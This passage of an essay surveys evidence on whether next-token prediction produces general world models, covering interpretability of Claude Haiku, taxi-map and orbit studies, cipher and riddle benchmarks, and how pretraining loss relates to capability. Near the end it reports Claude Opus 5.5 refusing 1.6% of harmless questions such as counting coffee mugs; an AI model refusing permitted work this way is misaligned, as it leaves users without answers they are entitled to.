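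Haiku also shares features between languages. Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for "small" and for the idea of an opposite, along with others that tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the question. The edit needed about four to six times the features' normal strength, so it was far from a natural state of the network. English seems to be the default, because the shared features have stronger direct links to English words. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that sharing increases with size.

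These findings come from a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The imitation network also doesn't explain attention, which carries out part of the computation about opposites. A commenter on *The Cathedral and the Stones* adds that Anthropic has a financial interest in people believing that its models do something sophisticated. That is a reason to want replications in open models. But the edits to Haiku changed its answers as predicted, which would be hard to explain if the features didn't reflect how the model works. Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the findings can't all be attributed to pretraining.

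### A street map that looked incoherent

The strongest contrary evidence came from models whose predictions looked excellent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a simplified version of Connect 4 to explain why good predictions can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and may use any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules of such a world if it is right about every legal next token, but the random program shows that a model can be right nearly all the time and have recovered almost nothing.

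"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) tested transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "NW". The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could read the taxi's current position from the model's activity 91% of the time. But a model should also allow exactly the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a test of this, where a perfect model scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and a model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

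Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional slips in reading a correct map didn't seem to explain this. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The models also handled detours poorly. When software replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, only 8% of its routes were valid.

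Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they edited the model's internal record of the taxi's position to put it next to its destination, the model's next turn led there. This worked in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The model also has a kind of compass for the direction of the destination. Without it, the model kept making legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

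The model made illegal turns because it lost track of where it was on the map. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. Training routes started nine moves from their destination, while the routes that produced the strange map typically covered 32 moves. Late in a long ride, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can drown it out. In one common type of failure, removing this interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 80%. Most mix-ups did not lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

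Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. In every pair, the random-route model represented the two endpoints as the same place, although 94 of the pairs had failed the test of continuations. This largely overturns the 2024 conclusion about that model. The model still fails in practice, since even with a perfect map it would give bad directions if it lost track of its position. The finding also may not extend to the shortest-route model, which handled detours much worse. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games distinguished positions far better than one trained on championship games. Random sequences probably help a network learn the whole structure because they include many states that experts avoid.

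They also gave large language models a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on the test of continuations. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues after each set. Given the taxi study, such a score is weaker evidence that a model has no coherent representation of the puzzle, but it still shows that the model doesn't apply one consistently.

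### Orbits without Newton

The other study that critics often cite is about planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to

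m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers trained the model a little further to predict the size of the gravitational force from some examples, then used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas left out distance. A few examples should have been enough if the model already relied on Newton's law. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the nearest known cases, the program recovered the correct law every time.

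In a small additional test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fill in missing forces from ten given values, and mostly did badly. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise the law in the data, not whether they knew it.

An orbit predictor may not need forces, however. Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Newton explained those shapes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that similar transformers can learn to use either orbit shapes or forces. They first identified a problem with the original model, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens without encoding that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was badly distorted.

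Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary numbers instead, and trained the models on slightly noisy positions to make them more robust. They used probes to read physical quantities from the networks and scored each reading on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Earlier positions the model could use | Score for the force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
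| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it when given a long history of positions, but to calculate the force when given only the last two. The long history also gave better predictions, so training for accuracy favours Kepler's method over Newton's. This evidence comes from probes, so it has the weakness that editing overcame in the Othello work. But it explains well why a model can predict orbits without Newton's law. Training rewards whatever predicts the data best, which may not be what a physicist most wants to know.

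The 2025 study found something similar in Othello. After further training to output the whole board, a network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were the same as on the real one. The taxi model's grouping of intersections with the same legal turns fits this pattern. Next-token training pushes a network strongly to distinguish situations that call for different next tokens, and less strongly to distinguish those that differ only later. Even so, what the networks learned was useful for other tasks. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

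*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports on transformers trained to predict the next state in an artificial world where one move can undo another. They correctly predicted 100% of the transitions they had seen, but less than 1% of those that could be inferred only from the fact that one move reverses another. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. The same network reached 97% when the researchers trained it on the same paths with a compositional method. These networks had at most about 10 million weights, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a large language model. Still, it is direct evidence that training to predict each next step can fail to teach a simple general rule that another form of training can teach.

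### Arithmetic from many rules

Arithmetic is a useful test for large language models because people know a method that works for any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a method in four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this shifted the answer towards 38, the component mattered for the calculation.

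Most of the arithmetic depended on about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Each tends to follow a simple rule. One, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but many rules together make the correct number more probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off, and switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where that rule applied.

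This method differs from both the long addition children learn at school and a list of memorised answers. In the main model Nikankin and colleagues studied, about 3,200 neurons do most of the computation for addition. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers and get no more than 1,000, so each neuron must help with many sums. The method is less reliable than long addition because the neurons' combined support for the right answer is sometimes too weak. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models read a whole number such as 226 as one token, so models that read separate digits may work differently.

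Haiku also adds numbers by combining partial answers. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gives 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

They also found that the feature for 6 + 9 is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, as well as in explicit sums. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 ends at minute 45. It is also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which a reader can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998.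 The feature handles only one small piece of addition, but Haiku uses it wherever a text calls for that piece.

### Which mechanisms are general

The table applies the conditions set out earlier to these findings. "Used" means that editing or removing the mechanism changed the output as expected.

| Mechanism | Where researchers found it | Works on unfamiliar inputs? | Used? | Serves different kinds of task? |
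| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Small networks trained on Othello | Yes | Yes | No |
| Street map | 1.5-billion-weight network trained on routes | Partly; fails on long routes | Yes | No |
| Newton's law | Small networks trained on orbits | Only with two earlier positions, if at all | Not tested | No |
| Induction heads | Language models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
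| Arithmetic rules | Language models with 6 to 70 billion weights | Mostly, for small numbers | Yes | Not tested |
| Rhyme planning | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably | Yes | Only in verse so far |
| Concepts shared across languages | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably | Yes | Across languages |
| Feature for 6 + 9 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Induction heads meet all the conditions, and Haiku's addition features come close. The Othello board and the street map are general only within their own domains, but the networks that learned them were each trained on a single domain and had no other tasks in which to reuse a mechanism. Such networks are good for testing whether prediction can produce an accurate internal model, because researchers know the true board or map. Testing whether a mechanism carries over from one subject to another requires models trained on varied text, and the evidence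 from those models consists of a few well-chosen examples.

Counting a network's general mechanisms may also underestimate what it can do with specialized ones. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt in which Haiku had to complete a line of code with the value of (4 + 5) × 3. Features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9. Other features indicated that the expression had another step, and the model multiplied the 9 by 3 and answered 27. A network that can recombine small rules like this can solve problems for which it has no single method, although researchers have traced the process in only a handful of cases.

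## What the training task leaves in behaviour

Researchers have traced the inner workings of large models in only a few cases, so most evidence about the models' breadth comes from testing them on tasks. The results can also show how a model learned. If it learned ciphers and arithmetic because they helped it predict text, it may still make the mistakes one would expect of a text predictor.

### Deriving mistakes from the objective

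Biologists often explain what an animal is good at by the problems it has had to solve. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, and it remembers places better than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They asked what next-token training on internet text rewards, used the answer to predict where models would make mistakes, and tested those predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

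"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model will be more accurate when the task is common in text, when the right answer is a probable piece of text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is probable too. This should hold even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher, where each message has one right answer, however improbable that answer is as text.

Common tasks should be easier because the model has had more practice at them. The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule:

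P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". For a perfect decoder, only "owl" can produce "bjy", so P(input | answer) is zero for every other word and P(answer) makes no difference. Now suppose an imperfect decoder gives "bjy" a probability of 0.98 if the word is "owl" and 0.02 if it is "own". Suppose also that after "a bridge of their", "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl". Then the odds are

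"own" : "owl" = 0.02 × 1,000 : 0.98 × 1 ≈ 20 : 1

and the decoder will nearly always write "own". The same slight uncertainty does no harm when the right word is "own". McCoy and colleagues tried a sentence about people building a bridge of their owl, and GPT-4 did answer "own". They don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did.

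With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sequences of jumbled words. The choice of shift mattered even more. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common online. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. The table gives some of its other scores.

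| Task | Probable case | Score | Improbable case | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit: × 9/5, + 32 | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is jumbled | 53% |
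| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is an ordinary sentence | 21% | Input is jumbled | 11% |

The improbable tasks aren't inherently harder, since a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and people write about the two orders about equally often, which supports the explanation that performance depends on how common a task is. Trouble identifying letters inside tokens can't explain the results either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

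Someone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2, so GPT-4 apparently had no general procedure for shifts that it could apply without working step by step. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for a model than others. They asked for direct answers, and letting a model work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially. Their figures are also dated, because they come from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in June 2023.

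The title of their paper attributes these patterns to autoregression, but the data probably matter at least as much. A network trained to fill in blanks in the same text would also encounter a shift of 13 far more often than a shift of 2, and would also learn that "own" is more probable than "owl". The patterns therefore come from learning to predict human text, and may not depend on predicting it one token at a time.

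### Models trained to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in hidden reasoning before answering, which made it a natural test of how lasting these effects are. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to the preview version of September 2024. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable.

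With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For instance, it correctly formed words from the second letters of other words 99.9% of the time. To check whether the tasks had become too easy to show a gap, the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the sentences in the cipher task were less probable, it was again better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and letter tasks, even when its accuracy was the same.

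McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model generates its hidden reasoning in the same way as any other text, so its reasoning may also be biased towards probable text. They propose letting models run program code, since a program that shifts letters is equally accurate whether or not the result is plausible.

Cipher tests in two 2025 papers fit both findings. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o handled ordinary text better than random text when the cipher shifted letters by 12 places. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is rarer in text than a shift of 3. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

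### Riddles and strange programming languages in 2026

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 people on 30 such pairs, each made up of a riddle and its altered version.

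| | Real riddles | Altered riddles with no trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always treated it as a trick question. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Treating the altered version as a trick question is the same kind of error as writing "own" for "owl".

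The comparison with people is less fair on the real riddles, because the models had probably seen many of them and the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The models also didn't use extended reasoning, which had helped o1 with rare tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a plain answer to most of the altered riddles, so not every model has the habit.

Programming languages allow a test with a larger gap in familiarity. GitHub lists about 340 times as many projects under Python as under Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set models the same 80 short problems in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any obscure language, even with several attempts and feedback. The inventors of the obscure languages also made them awkward on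 purpose, so rarity is only part of the reason for the low scores, and the test is less clean than comparing shifts of 2 and 3.

The result also depended heavily on how the models were allowed to work. GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when it had to write a program straight from the documentation. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let it edit files, run programs without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem. It then solved 79, mainly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck programs. Claude Opus 4.6 used the same method and solved 64. In one case, its 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck failed, so it wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, which worked. Nobody had suggested this method to either model. When the researchers forbade it,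 the scores fell to 29 and 27.

These models were still much worse at writing the unfamiliar language than the familiar one, as *Embers of Autoregression* would predict, but they found a way to turn the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Weaker models couldn't do this when they were only told how. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also got a library of helper code.

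### New games and a robot

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether a model can cope with unfamiliar problems. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

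ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, kept notes as it played, tracking objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic notation of its own. It also built tools for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only retrieves what usually follows. Some of the rise in scores since March may come from practice, because a developer who knows what a test looks like can train on similar games. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also shows how much the software around a model can matter. But no model in March could have reached even the lower score.

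Language models can also control robots, to some extent. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, had them control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they direct a separate, already trained controller. The language model then does the planning and interpretation, while the controller keeps the robot upright.

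Systems that write programs, work out the rules of new games and direct a robot around a kitchen are competent at more than one kind of task. Pretraining is not the only source of this breadth, though, because these systems were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The same models still fail at some tasks that look trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

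The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted a group of four variants as solved only if a model would answer each variant correctly four times, 16 correct answers in all. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%.

Under LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a model that got each answer right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of the questions and on at least one try for 97.9%. Its results were therefore consistent on nearly every question, including the roughly 2% it always got wrong. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

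When one of the better models failed a group, it had usually failed only one of the four variants. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but almost never failed the other three, so they had at least some ability to do that kind of task.

To find weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong during the test's development, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four people had solved. People working without tools still got only 90.8% of the remaining questions right. The best models beat that on a single try, even though the questions were chosen in a way that favoured people. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question four times, so we don't know how consistent they would be.

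### Jagged ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses such failures in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A "jagged" system excels at some problems but fails surprisingly on similar ones. When a person can solve one kind of problem, we can usually guess what else they can do, but Mitchell argues that we can't do this with an AI system. She cites an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems, such as five of the kiwis someone picked being smaller than average, and the models they tested did substantially worse. She also quotes Sutskever, who still thinks prediction leads to understanding but says models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

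Mitchell traces this unevenness to how language models learn. People explore, act on the world and care about the results, while a model in training passively predicts tokens. She concludes that if language models have world models at all, those world models aren't like ours. She is also wary of tests designed for people, such as bar exams, whose designers assume that candidates haven't memorised a large part of the internet. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network judged skin lesions partly by whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often put rulers next to malignant lesions. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals, who also can't explain their answers.

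One reply is that human ability is jagged too, and the tests above support this. In *The Riddle Riddle*, changing a word or two moved people's accuracy by 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the models', but in the opposite direction. When Kelly and colleagues tested people on all their candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and procedures (76%) and best on pictures (84%). On the questions in the final test, models averaged 98% on mathematics and procedures but 83% on pictures. Judged against a language model's abilities, a person who can spot a hidden key at once but miscopies the capital letters in a sentence might look just as odd.

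This is a good answer to anyone who says that uneven ability across subjects makes a system narrow, because by that standard nobody is general. It is a weaker answer to Mitchell's point about similar problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, which is the pattern she describes. People may be more consistent across variants of an easy question, but the test doesn't show whether they are.

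Jaggedness in this sense is mainly a problem for users, because it is hard to know which cases to withhold from a system that fails on one picture and not on three others like it. Jaggedness limits breadth only where it makes a model too unreliable to do a task, and the best models now fail rarely enough that this excludes few of the skills in the test.

### Which failures the training task explains

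Some failures are what we would expect from a text predictor. McCoy and colleagues predicted the failures they found before running the tests, which makes their explanation more convincing than one found afterwards. The errors on altered riddles fit the same explanation, and so may the errors on the kiwi problem, because textbook problems rarely include an irrelevant number. The training task still affected behaviour in late 2026, but errors of this type made up only 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. In those answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

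A much larger share, 73%, came from misreading pictures. Models mostly misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, often when one object partly hid another. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy, using 2,876 questions designed so that nobody could guess the answers from the text alone.

Extra reasoning helps much less with these errors than with the others. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of groups it solved consistently rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. A model can correct a slip in a calculation by going over it again, but more reasoning won't help if it never detected the fifth key on a ring. The training data may be partly responsible, since captions seldom give the exact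 number of keys in a photograph. But the argument from text prediction doesn't imply that a model should be bad at this in particular.

Other failures come from later training. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, such as counting coffee mugs. Treating those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Base models are not trained to refuse requests. Developers add that training later so that models turn down dangerous requests, and it also makes them turn down some harmless ones.

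## How much ability comes from prediction and how much from later training

After pretraining, Claude Opus 5.5 learned to refuse harmless questions, and it may have learned much else. The leading systems of 2026 have all had extensive reinforcement learning. If most of their skill comes from that training, their success is only weak evidence that next-token prediction is a general task.

### How reinforcement learning changes the target

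Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts a model's weights by almost the same rule as pretraining:

pretraining: increase the sum of ln p(token | document so far)

RLVR: increase the sum of A × ln p(token | attempt so far)

In RLVR, the model writes the attempt itself, and A is the attempt's score minus the average score of all attempts at the same problem, as in the 17 × 24 example. RLVR would be the same as pretraining if A were always 1 and the attempts were documents.

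The change gives the model a different target. In the class where 80% of the children answer 27 + 35 with 62 and the rest write 52, pretraining on their answers leads a model towards giving 62 a probability of 0.80 and 52 a probability of 0.20. If RLVR then scores 62 as right and 52 as wrong, the model's average score equals the probability it gives to 62, so training pushes that probability towards 1. By the time it reaches 0.99, the model is much better at arithmetic, but its loss on the children's answers has risen from 0.500 to 0.929. RLVR can therefore make a model more capable while making it worse at predicting people.

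McGoldrick describes two chess programs that differ in the same way. One learned from grandmaster games and should repeat a common blunder about as often as grandmasters make it. The other has explored every possible game and should never make that blunder. He concludes that RLVR lets a model learn from ideas that its training text never contained. But his second program is idealised, because no language model can explore every possible answer, and RLVR can strengthen only the attempts that a model makes.

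RLVR therefore depends heavily on how often the starting model is already right. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of being right, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one right answer. With a 1% chance, that falls to 7.7%, and with a 0.01% chance, it falls to 0.08%. When all eight attempts fail, each gets the average score, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10^500 of writing a particular 100-token solution, so RLVR would never get started without pretraining to make right answers common enough to reward.

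Board games don't need this help, because a typical turn in chess has only a few dozen legal moves and even random play sometimes wins. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. AlphaZero comes close to McGoldrick's second program. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. So reinforcement learning without pretraining can also produce a narrow system.

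RLVR is also a slow way to teach facts. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is, while the four words "I really like chocolate" carried about 13 bits for the cautious model. But a few bits can be enough to teach a model which of its own methods work.

### Loss as a guide to ability

Pachocki thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If he is right, a model's loss should be a good guide to what it can do.

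The 2024 study *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested whether models that predict text better are also more capable, using about 30 open models from different developers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text, then compared this with its average score on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The results fell close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. Among these models, which had gone through little besides pretraining, how well a model predicted text was an excellent guide to its ability. The study can't show that better prediction causes the abilities, because training a larger model on more text usually improves both.

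OpenAI has published a similar record for its own models. It measured each base model's loss on in-house code that it had kept out of the training text. The table gives most of the values, taken from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), and OpenAI's descriptions of some of them.

| Models built on this base | Date | Loss | OpenAI's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
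| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| GPT-4o, o1 | May 2024 | 0.904 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | – |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 | – |
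| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A fall in loss from 0.986 to 0.761 means that the typical uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1, a measure called perplexity. Pachocki reports that OpenAI tests its models on unsolved mathematical problems, and that it began to get major results one after another when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects still more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

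The descriptions fit the idea that new abilities appear as the loss falls, but OpenAI wrote them afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models also had newer and larger rounds of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the improvement came from lower loss and how much from reinforcement learning.

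According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This would be expected if better prediction requires a network to do more work before each token. It also suggests that learning more facts is not the only reason loss falls.

### The same loss with different abilities

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with examples in which loss is a poor guide. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

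| Model | Pretraining loss | Trained to reason at length? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | No | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | No | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | Yes | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | Yes | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, yet both reasoning models scored higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain, though, comes from the extra computing o3 uses on each question to write out long reasoning before it answers.

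Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These loss values can't be compared with OpenAI's. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 entered post-training together, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of pretraining. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss, 0.237 against 0.243, and scored 179.4 against 177.4. If the two models received similar later training, this small gain probably came from better pretraining.

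OpenAI's loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

"Almost entirely" may be too strong. A skill that few texts call for barely affects the average loss, so a base model could have improved at many such skills while its loss hardly changed. The loss fell by about the same amount, 0.028, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, alongside a gain of 10 points. But the main claim holds up well. OpenAI built GPT-5, its next flagship, on a base with a loss of 0.893, worse than GPT-4.5's, so it evidently expected later training to make up the difference.

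### Splitting the credit

A few pairs of models can't show how much later training usually contributes. For a better estimate, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted the formula

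ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

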